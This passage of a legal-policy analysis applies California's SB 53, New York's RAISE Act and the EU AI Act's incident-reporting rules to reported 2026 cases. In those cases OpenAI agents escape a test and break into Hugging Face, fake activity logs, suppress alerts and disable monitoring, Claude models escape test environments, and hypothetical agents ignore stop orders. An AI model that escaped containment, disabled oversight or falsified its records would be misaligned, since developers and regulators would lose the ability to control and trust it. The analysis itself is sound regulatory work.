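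On the broad reading, smaller harm is enough if the underlying risk was catastrophic. The intrusion would then qualify only if there was a foreseeable and material risk that it would cost more than $1 billion. The public evidence does not come close to establishing that such a loss was foreseeable. There is an argument that it was, since many companies build on software from Hugging Face and a worse breach might have spread to them. The attorney general has also called the attack "entirely foreseeable", but foreseeing a break-in is different from foreseeing a billion-dollar loss. The intrusion probably does not meet this provision on either reading.

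**Deception.** This is the only provision that does not depend on harm, so only it could plausibly have applied. Arnold and Llerena found each part of it uncertain. They thought the agents might simply have used all available means to solve the task, and noted that public reporting did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their efforts.

METR's finding about the logs, published a month later, provides much of the missing evidence. A false activity log misleads whoever relies on it to supervise the agent. Meeting the definition would still require showing that the agents faked the entries to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring, rather than, for example, to make an unfinished task look complete.

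KQED overstated SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations when it said that OpenAI did not have to report because the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". The exclusion applies only to the deception provision, so an agent that injured someone during a test would still trigger a report. It also covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability, so Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply.

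Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining requirement, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to satisfy. They argue that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential consequences of its actions, and that an intrusion with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm the statute addresses.

There is also a reasonable argument that the intrusion did demonstrate an increased risk. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on a real company, and their developer did not realise until the victim got in touch. Anyone who had assessed the risk on the assumption that the test environment and monitoring would hold should have raised their estimate afterwards. OpenAI could reply that the models were just as dangerous the day before, so the intrusion revealed a risk without increasing it. The word "demonstrates" seems to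 favour the first view, because the provision concerns what an event shows, but the question is open.

Snow's answer was reasonable given the facts public on 10 August, but the finding about the logs makes the question harder to decide. OpenAI could still defend a decision not to report, but the defence would have to rest almost entirely on the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk", and two competent engineers might disagree about whether the incident met that standard.

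### The attorney general's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He had announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed the company in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the suit's two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. The second is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the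 danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

Beyond Hugging Face, the allegations include attacks on databases of software code, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. International Business Times UK cautions that the company counted these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

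The state is seeking injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the intrusion and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

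Bonta cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute on the front page of the complaint, but not SB 53. The omission is only weak evidence that he agrees with Cal OES that OpenAI had no duty to report.

Under SB 53's reporting rule, the state would have to prove that a listed event happened and that OpenAI failed to report it. Claims of unfair competition or nuisance do not require proof of an injury, a billion-dollar loss or deception by a model. Bonta could therefore win this case without showing that the intrusion was reportable, or lose it even if it was.

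The remedies differ too. SB 53's $1 million maximum fine matters little to a company of OpenAI's size. The older laws let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which is probably what the state wants most. A prosecutor who thought OpenAI had broken the reporting rule might still prefer to lead with claims under the older laws.

The front page also does not rule out a role for SB 53 later in the case. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" practices, and California courts let plaintiffs prove one by showing a breach of another statute. SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework applies even if no critical safety incident has occurred. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with "its own internal policies". If those policies include the published framework, the alleged conduct might breach SB 53 even though the intrusion fell below the reporting threshold.

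The lawsuit shows that California can pursue a company over an incident the company did not have to report, but an investigation is slower than a report. The state learned of the 80 losses of control through an investigation that began after the most serious known attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

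### Anthropic's three intrusions

In July Anthropic said that its Claude models had broken out of their testing environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these intrusions or a similar incident that Meta disclosed, and this appears to be right.

These were losses of control in the ordinary sense, but the loss-of-control provision and the one on weights both require injury, and the accounts mention none. The accounts also mention no losses close to $1 billion. If the losses had been that large, it would have mattered whether the three intrusions counted as one incident or three.

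Deception is again the only category that could apply, and it looks unlikely here. Leaving a test environment is not in itself deception, and tricking the three organisations would not count. The provision would cover the intrusions only if there were evidence that a model had concealed its actions from Anthropic, such as by altering logs or giving an engineer a false answer, and that the concealment showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Nothing in the public accounts of the July disclosure resembles METR's finding about OpenAI's agents.

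Someone would also first have to trace each intrusion to a frontier model, because companies test their smaller models too.

### OpenAI's monitoring disclosure

OpenAI's disclosure in October is a better test of the deception provision, because it concerned the company's own monitoring. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had discovered that agents it deployed internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta refers to the disclosure in his lawsuit. Internal deployment is ordinary use rather than evaluation, so the exception for evaluations probably does not apply.

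An agent that disabled monitoring without trying to hide it would probably be outside the provision, which requires "deceptive techniques" as well as a weakened control. One could argue that silencing an alarm is itself deceptive, since staff will take the silence to mean that all is well, but on that reading almost any interference with monitoring would count as deception, and the "deceptive" requirement would exclude very little.

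A harder case would be an agent that disabled monitoring and then falsely denied it when engineers asked. Whether OpenAI had to report such an agent would depend on nonpublic evidence held by the company.

Whether the provision applies depends most on the order of events. The model must use deception "to subvert" controls or monitoring, but this agent would have weakened the monitoring first and lied afterwards. If engineers had already restored the monitoring when they questioned the agent, the lie did not subvert it. If the monitoring was still down and the denial led them to leave it that way for another day, the lie helped keep the control disabled, and the provision's wording fits well. Timestamps for the change, the denial and the repair would show which happened.

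It also matters whether the agent's denial was a lie. Language models often give wrong accounts of their own work, and an agent that no longer had a record of its earlier steps might deny them by mistake. OpenAI could check what text the agent had available when it answered. If that text included the command the agent had just run, an honest error would be much less likely. Written reasoning about what to tell staff would be stronger evidence of a lie, although its absence would not prove much.

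Then there is the increase in catastrophic risk. Some useful evidence would be:

- what the agent, and any other agents under the same monitoring, could have done while it was weakened, and for how long;
- whether the same model does it again when engineers recreate the situation;
- how capable the model is in the areas that the definition covers, such as unsupervised cyberattacks;
- how far OpenAI's most recent assessment of catastrophic risk relied on the monitoring that the agent weakened.

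An agent that repeatedly switched off oversight while it had access to critical systems, and then hid this, would be one of the clearest cases likely to arise under the provision. An agent that could reach a handful of test files for ten minutes would be a very weak case.

The provision does not mention malice, so it would still cover such an agent if its motive were harmless. An agent that deceives its developer to finish a harmless task has still deceived its developer. Motive mainly affects the level of risk, since an over-eager agent may be easier to correct than one trying to escape supervision.

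The public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported its October findings to Cal OES, because the reports are confidential. The same is true of the Hugging Face intrusion. Snow's statement means the state did not think a report was required, but a company can still send one.

### Three invented cases

Real incidents so far have involved break-ins without injuries, so they test only part of the definition. Three hypothetical incidents help show where its other limits are.

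In February 2027 a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a developer's newest model, and nobody is hurt. Because of the injury requirement, the developer does not have to report the theft.

The theft does not meet the definition of catastrophic risk, because people stole the weights and the model itself did none of the three things that the definition lists. This is true even if the developer lost more than $1 billion in property, which it might argue because the model cost $2 billion to train and the definition includes intangible property. The result would probably change if the model had copied out its own weights and faked a log to hide it, since a powerful model that secretly copies itself out is strong evidence of increased risk.

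**One injury after a loss of control.** In March 2027 an agent built on a frontier model keeps running warehouse machinery after its operator orders it to stop, and a conveyor breaks a technician's wrist. Once the developer learns of the incident, it has to report it in all three states. If the machinery is still running and could kill someone, the 24-hour emergency deadline applies.

Small changes to the facts would alter the answer. If the technician had broken her wrist by slipping on the stairs on her way to the off switch, the developer could argue that the loss of control came before the injury but did not "cause" it. If nobody had told the agent to stop, and it was correctly following a badly written schedule, there would probably have been no loss of control and so no duty to report, even with the same injury.

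In April 2027 an agent running on a frontier model, acting without human oversight, carries out a cyberattack that costs a payments company $900 million. The attack injures nobody, and the agent does not deceive its developer.

The two readings of "materialization" give different answers here, though they probably did not for Hugging Face. On the narrow reading, the developer does not have to report because the loss is $100 million below the threshold. On the broad reading, it must report, because an attack that cost $900 million very likely carried a material risk of costing more than $1 billion, and the loss is harm that resulted from that risk. The narrow reading is more natural, as the previous section explained, so the largest AI cyberattack in history could well go unreported under all three laws.

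The result could also depend on which costs count. Suppose the company spends another $150 million rebuilding its computer systems. If that counts as damage to property, the total is $1.05 billion and the attack is reportable on either reading. Losses also take time to add up. If the first estimate is $900 million and the final figure, eight months later, is $1.1 billion, the duty to report on the narrow reading may not arise until long after the attack is over.

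## Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The $900 million cyberattack that could go unreported under all three American laws would very probably count as a "serious incident" under the European Union's AI Act. The Act sets no minimum loss, and it does not matter whether the model acted alone or under human supervision. The main gap in the European rules is that they may not cover models that a company is still testing. OpenAI was testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face.

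### The four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes. DLA Piper (2025) lists them:

- someone dies, or their health is seriously damaged;
- critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible;
- someone breaches duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
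- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and DLA Piper reports broad criticism from industry about the resulting confusion.

**Death and health.** A single death is enough in Europe, even if it results from an ordinary mistake such as a model's wrong dosing advice. The American definition of catastrophic risk leaves such deaths out. The word "indirectly" also covers longer chains of events, such as a doctor choosing the wrong treatment after relying on software that misread a scan. For injuries, though, the European threshold can be higher. The American provision on loss of control requires only "bodily injury", so a burnt hand could be reportable in California but probably isn't "serious harm" in Europe.

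**Critical infrastructure** is, roughly, the facilities and networks that essential services such as electricity and water depend on. A disruption must be both serious and irreversible to qualify. If an agent cut off a city's power for six hours before engineers restored it, the event probably would not qualify unless the power cut also killed someone or seriously damaged property.

**Fundamental rights.** A recruitment tool that systematically rejects women could break EU equal-treatment law, which would make the event a serious incident. The American laws have nothing comparable. The fundamental rights outcome is the only one of the four without the word "serious", so on a literal reading a single unlawful rejection would be enough.

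**Property and the environment.** The American threshold for property damage is $1 billion, while the Act requires only "serious" harm. This lower threshold is harder to apply because a company can't tell from the text whether €200,000 of damage is serious, or whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

All four are harm triggers because the incident must lead to the harm. The definition has no counterpart to the American deception provision, so if a model deceived its developer to disable monitoring but harmed nobody, the incident might be reportable in California without being a serious incident in the EU.

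### Who has to report

The Act uses "provider" for a company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. Article 73 places a reporting duty on providers of high-risk systems, and Article 55 places a different one on providers of the most capable models.

High-risk systems include those used for hiring, policing and access to essential services, and those used as safety components in regulated products. Article 73 of the Act requires their providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure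 or a "widespread infringement".

The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

Article 73 requires less reporting for products that other EU laws already cover. When a high-risk system is a medical device, the article requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If an AI-controlled insulin pump killed a patient, the manufacturer would report the death under the medical-device rules instead.

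Article 55 applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the nearest European equivalent of a frontier model. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also report to national authorities where appropriate. Reports are due "without undue delay", but the Act sets no number of days.

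### Which duties apply now

The model providers' duty took effect on 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*), but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026 (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The AI Office first used its enforcement powers on 29 August, when it sent formal requests for information about safety, security and copyright. A company that gives an incorrect or misleading answer risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

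The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The timing for high-risk systems is less clear. The Commission originally expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

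White & Case notes that the delay affects only Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the reporting duty seems to have started on schedule. However, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the postponed rules are sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and section 1 contains the test for whether a system is high-risk. Until that test applies, it is hard to say that any company provides a high-risk system, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, although a regulator could argue otherwise.

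The amendments did not postpone the model providers' duty. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes to the Act, none of them to the definition of a serious incident.

Most of the Commission's guidance concerns the Article 73 duty, which has been delayed. In September 2025 the Commission issued draft guidelines on Article 73 and a reporting template, and invited comments until 7 November. The Act had set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the guidelines. The draft excludes incidents that model providers must report under Article 55 (European Commission, 2025). The Commission published a separate template for those providers on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

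### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission, sets out the details of the model providers' duty. It contains ten commitments on safety and security, and the ninth covers incident reporting. Most leading Western AI companies signed the code, but Meta did not, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A company that has not signed must still report serious incidents, but it has to work out for itself what "without undue delay" means.

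The code sets four deadlines for a first report. The table compares them with the outer limits in Article 73.

| What the incident led to | Code of Practice (models) | Article 73 (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | No separate limit |
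| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days | 15 days (2 if a widespread infringement) |

Under the code, the time to report runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

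The first report must cover seven matters:

- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved;
- what material shows the model's involvement;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The company can record what it does not yet know. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

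The company must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, meaning that it has taken measures to repair the harm where possible and to reduce the risk. This report must add a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must also describe related patterns from the company's monitoring. A company that takes a year to resolve an incident could therefore submit its full explanation 14 months after the event, and the AI Office would receive only the periodic updates in the meantime.

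Under the code, companies must also look for incidents by checking police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must make it easier for users and businesses that build on their models to report problems, and keep the records for at least five years. Samwald and colleagues explain that record-keeping has to start before an incident occurs, because evidence is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident.

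The code does not require a separate report for a near miss, so a company with no serious incidents has nothing to report under this commitment, however many near misses it has had. The final report on a serious incident may include data on near misses, and a near miss can require a company to reassess its safety framework.

### Security breaches in which nobody is hurt

The five-day deadline covers "a serious cybersecurity breach" and does not mention injury or financial loss. The code's definition of weight exfiltration includes unauthorised access as well as copying, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. On this wording, a signatory would have to tell the AI Office within five days if a foreign intelligence service copied its best model. The state laws do not require a report of such a theft when nobody is hurt.

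However, the code's deadlines apply to "serious incidents", and under its glossary, the Act's definition takes priority for any term defined in Article 3. The definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity. On a strict reading, a company therefore has to report a breach only if it leads to one of the four listed harms, and the code merely shortens the deadline. The company would have five days instead of 15 to report a cyberattack that destroyed €50 million of equipment, and would not have to report a harmless intrusion.

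The strict reading is coherent, but the broader one fits the code better. Theft of weights rarely injures anyone directly, so it would be a strange example if the drafters meant to cover only breaches with a listed harm. Companies are also asked to interpret the code's commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

The disagreement matters less in practice because many breaches could also fall within Article 3(49). Stolen weights might be worth billions of euros, so losing exclusive control of them is arguably serious harm to property. A theft of personal data may expose a breach of EU data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. A signatory would therefore be wise to report a serious breach even if nobody was hurt, though it remains uncertain whether the Act itself requires this.

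### A definition written for systems

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers an incident or malfunction "of an AI system", but Article 55 applies to providers of models. The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a chat interface or tools that let it act.

On a literal reading, an event that involves only a model cannot be a serious incident. If thieves copied a model's weights from a server, for example, no AI system would have malfunctioned. The model's provider would have to report only when a system built on the model caused one of the four harms. Supporters of this reading can argue that companies facing large fines should be able to rely on the words of a definition. The code is weak evidence against this reading because it is voluntary and the Act's definitions take precedence over it.

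The Institute for Law & AI favours a purposive reading, which interprets the definition in light of the reporting duty's purpose. It argues that legislators imposed the duty on model providers because of the risks their models pose, so they must have meant it to cover incidents that arise from those models. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports this reading because it describes the duty as applying when the development or use of a model causes a serious incident. The Commission seems to take the same approach, since its November 2025 template is for serious incidents "involving" these models.

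The purposive reading is more convincing. Under the literal reading, a provider's duty would depend on whether the model was connected to other software when something went wrong, which has little to do with the danger. But a purposive reading can only resolve the difference between a system and a model. It can't easily remove the requirement that the incident lead to one of the four harms, which is in the same sentence of the definition and applies to systems and models alike.

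The two readings will often lead to the same result. An AI agent is a model connected to tools and instructions, so it is probably a system even on the literal reading. The dispute matters most for theft of model weights and for failures during training, before anyone has built a system around the model.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under EU rules

Article 73 almost certainly did not apply to the intrusion. OpenAI was running a hacking test, which is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, and the rules on high-risk systems have not started to apply. The remaining provisions to consider are Article 55 and the code.

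The first obstacle is that the model mainly responsible was not on the market. OpenAI described it as an "internal-only research model" comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 55 applies to providers of models that they have placed on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before then. He calls the gap structural because the most demanding tests of a model's abilities happen before release.

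Both points can be disputed. OpenAI already supplies other very capable models in Europe, so it is a provider with duties under Article 55, and that article does not expressly limit reportable incidents to those involving a released model. The intrusion also involved several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already released that model in the EU, it could not rely on the market argument for the model's part in the attack.

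The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026), but it is unclear how that applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. A stronger argument against the exemption is that it covers the testing but not an attack on another company's servers. That seems the more sensible reading, though a court might hesitate to adopt it because the attack resulted directly from the test.

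The code is broader on this point. Signatories, including OpenAI, commit to reporting incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the code says includes development before release. The code also requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. A company could still object that these commitments assume an eventual release, and that a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the Act.

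The second obstacle is the harm requirement. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health, and there are no reports of an irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Whether this was serious harm to property depends on the cost, which Arnold and Llerena described in July as limited. If the agents also took customers' personal data, that might also breach fundamental-rights duties.

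The code's five-day deadline fits the facts much better, since the agents carried out a cyberattack and gained extensive access. If that deadline applies to breaches without a listed harm, OpenAI would have only the market and research arguments against a duty to report. The case for a duty is stronger in Europe than in California, but it depends on at least two disputed points of interpretation being resolved in favor of a duty.

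### What OpenAI told the Commission

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but no public account identifies the legal provision it used. In late July, shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them "bilaterally" before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This suggests an informal briefing, though the companies could have filed reports under Article 55.

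In a separate incident, between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a message board. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which tried to exploit security flaws in the site, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). In September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. He would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company reported "without undue delay".

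The Next Web notes that nobody has said which obligation that report fell under either. Nothing was stolen and no measurable harm has come to light, so the incident does not clearly meet the definition in Article 3(49). OpenAI may have interpreted its duty broadly or decided that reporting was safer than staying silent. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so the filing does not show that OpenAI thought it had to report.

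OpenAI did not file a formal report on a third incident, known as RubyGems after the service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. A company can therefore be in contact with the regulator without filing a report, which is one reason not to treat the July briefing on Hugging Face as a formal notice.

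In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks on outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Commission has asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. These requests do not depend on whether the intrusions were serious incidents, but the companies could argue that the research exemption puts their testing outside the AI Office's authority.

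## Why legislators set the threshold high, and the objections

The EU counts a single death as a serious incident, while the American definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 casualties. California's SB 53 originally had a much broader reporting rule than the one enacted. The July 2025 version would have required developers to report any theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt, and any loss of control that damaged property. Both provisions were gone by September. The change had political causes, but there are also serious arguments for a high threshold.

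### The 2024 veto and the working group

SB 1047, Senator Wiener's earlier bill, would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. They would also have had to report incidents even if no one was injured. CalChamber (2024), the state's largest business lobby, called the reporting rule unreasonable and vague and argued that it would deter open-source development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it was premature and duplicated federal efforts.

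Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected to regulating models by size and cost when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and he wanted rules to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and how quickly they are changing. Incident reporting was not among his main objections. Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions, since nobody can enforce a voluntary commitment.

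Newsom's demand for evidence is hard to reconcile with a high threshold, because reports of smaller incidents are one of the few ways a government could get that evidence.

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group of academics. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, then regularly reviewing the incident reports and revising the criteria to fill gaps. It also suggested that legislators consider giving agencies the authority to expand the criteria themselves.

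SB 53 adopted a narrow initial list of reportable incident types but no means of expanding it. The state's yearly review does not cover these types, and Cal OES has no express power to add new ones.

### How SB 53 narrowed during 2025

In early 2025 SB 53 contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0. Wiener added transparency and incident-reporting duties after the working group finished its report, and business groups then began to object.

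The table compares three versions of the reporting rule. The first two come from the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| Provision | Bill as of 8 July 2025 | Committee's amendments, 16 July | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of model weights | Reportable without harm | Same | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Death, bodily injury or property damage | Death or bodily injury only |
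| Model deceives its developer to evade controls | Reportable, except in tests designed to elicit it | Same | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Casualties in "catastrophic risk" | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Harm may come from | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Same | A single incident |
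| Cyberattacks in "catastrophic risk" | Model conducts or assists in one | Same | Model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |

The injury requirements probably exclude far more events than the 50-casualty figure, which gets the most attention but came from an amendment that made the bill stricter. Under the July text, OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for not reporting the Hugging Face intrusion. That text would not have required evidence that the agents' faked logs increased catastrophic risk, and the loss of control might have qualified through property damage alone, depending on whether copied code and clean-up costs count.

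In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that these and other changes were made "to address opposition concerns". It did not say who had asked for the injury requirements, but in July a coalition led by CalChamber had urged lawmakers to focus on "actual risks and harms".

Lobbying also increased that summer. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* cites a report that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democrats over the previous year. Meta launched a political fund in California, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another. Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

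Industry pressure probably explains the injury requirements, but the only public evidence is the timing and the committee's one-line explanation. The industry was also divided, with Anthropic supporting the bill and the Consumer Technology Association (2025) asking Newsom in August to veto it. The Assembly passed the final version 45–7, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis.

### New York follows California

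New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a broader reporting rule. The rule covered a theft of model weights, for example, even if no one was injured, as long as the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass harm.

Governor Hochul answered with a proposal that copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*. Legislators first refused such a large change, then negotiated some of their provisions back in. They won a 72-hour deadline, a duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and a new state office to oversee AI, but lost a ban on releasing unsafe models. The definitions of a reportable event still followed SB 53.

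States have good reason to match their laws. Bommasani and colleagues consider harmonisation critical to reducing the burden on developers, and a company that must apply three different definitions during an emergency may apply all of them badly. But harmonisation does not require a high threshold. New York could have matched California's definitions and asked California to widen them, though it could not have forced California to agree.

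Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, said the compromise proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The compromise does go further than SB 53 on the reporting deadline, but not on the severity threshold.

### How many reports a regulator can use

Defenders of a high threshold most often argue that a regulator can read only so many reports. Minor events far outnumber serious ones, and someone has to read each report to tell which kind it describes. If the agency's staff does not grow with the number of reports, a low threshold will bury the important ones. Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly inclusive criteria in other fields "risk drowning signal in noise". They also note that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports at the US cybersecurity agency is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they think the benefits probably far exceed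 the cost.

Other sectors show that both too few and too many reports can be a problem:

- **Medical devices.** In 1986 Congress's audit office estimated that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress later made hospitals report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA now receives more than two million device reports a year from all sources, and since 2018 it has let manufacturers summarise many routine malfunctions in bulk.
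- **Data breaches.** In September 2018, a few months after stricter European rules took effect, the UK's data regulator was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line. Around a third came from organisations whose breaches turned out not to need reporting.
- **Aviation.** The voluntary system that NASA runs has received about 40,000 reports a year on average. Most describe events in which nobody was hurt.

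An agency can therefore manage a large number of reports if it has staff and a way to sort them. A mandate also does not guarantee that incidents will be reported. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

The comparison with medical devices also exaggerates the burden frontier developers would create. Thousands of companies make medical devices, but only a handful train frontier models. Even if ten companies each reported 80 losses of control a year, about the number California alleges at OpenAI, the total would be 800 reports, which a small team could read.

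The capacity argument is much stronger for deception. Coding agents sometimes claim to have run tests that they skipped. If every such claim counted as deceiving the developer to evade its controls, a large company might have thousands of reportable events a day. Some qualification was necessary, but requiring "materially increased catastrophic risk" excludes much more than skipped tests.

### What a regulator can learn from rare events

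A casualty threshold can greatly reduce the number of incidents a regulator learns about. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 injurious events a year, and the share of events that reach x casualties is 1/x. Only 20 events a year would then meet a threshold of 50 casualties. If the share were 1/x^1.5, large events would be rarer, and only about 3 a year would meet the threshold (1,000/50^1.5).

Suppose the underlying danger rises by half, perhaps because companies give agents more access. If events are independent, the number of reports typically varies by chance from year to year by about the square root of the expected number. The table shows how long the increase would take to reach twice that variation.

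| Casualties needed for a report | Reports a year (1/x) | Time to notice the rise | Reports a year (1/x^1.5) | Time to notice the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6 days | 1,000 | 6 days |
| 10 | 100 | 2 months | 32 | 6 months |
| 50 | 20 | 10 months | 3 | Almost 6 years |

In the worst case, the regulator would need almost six years to notice a change it could have seen within a week at the lowest threshold. AI companies release new models every few months, so by then the evidence would be about models that hardly anyone still used.

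The same numbers also support a high threshold. On the first curve, if no event could exceed a million casualties, the 20 largest events would account for roughly 70% of all casualties. A government that mainly wants to respond to disasters would therefore lose little by ignoring the other 980. On the steeper curve, the three largest events would account for only about 14%. Nobody knows which curve, if either, describes AI incidents.

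The three state laws would produce more reports than the bottom row suggests, because one injury is enough when a developer loses control of its model. They could also produce fewer, because a catastrophic risk must involve one of the listed kinds of conduct. The example best fits a law whose only test is 50 casualties.

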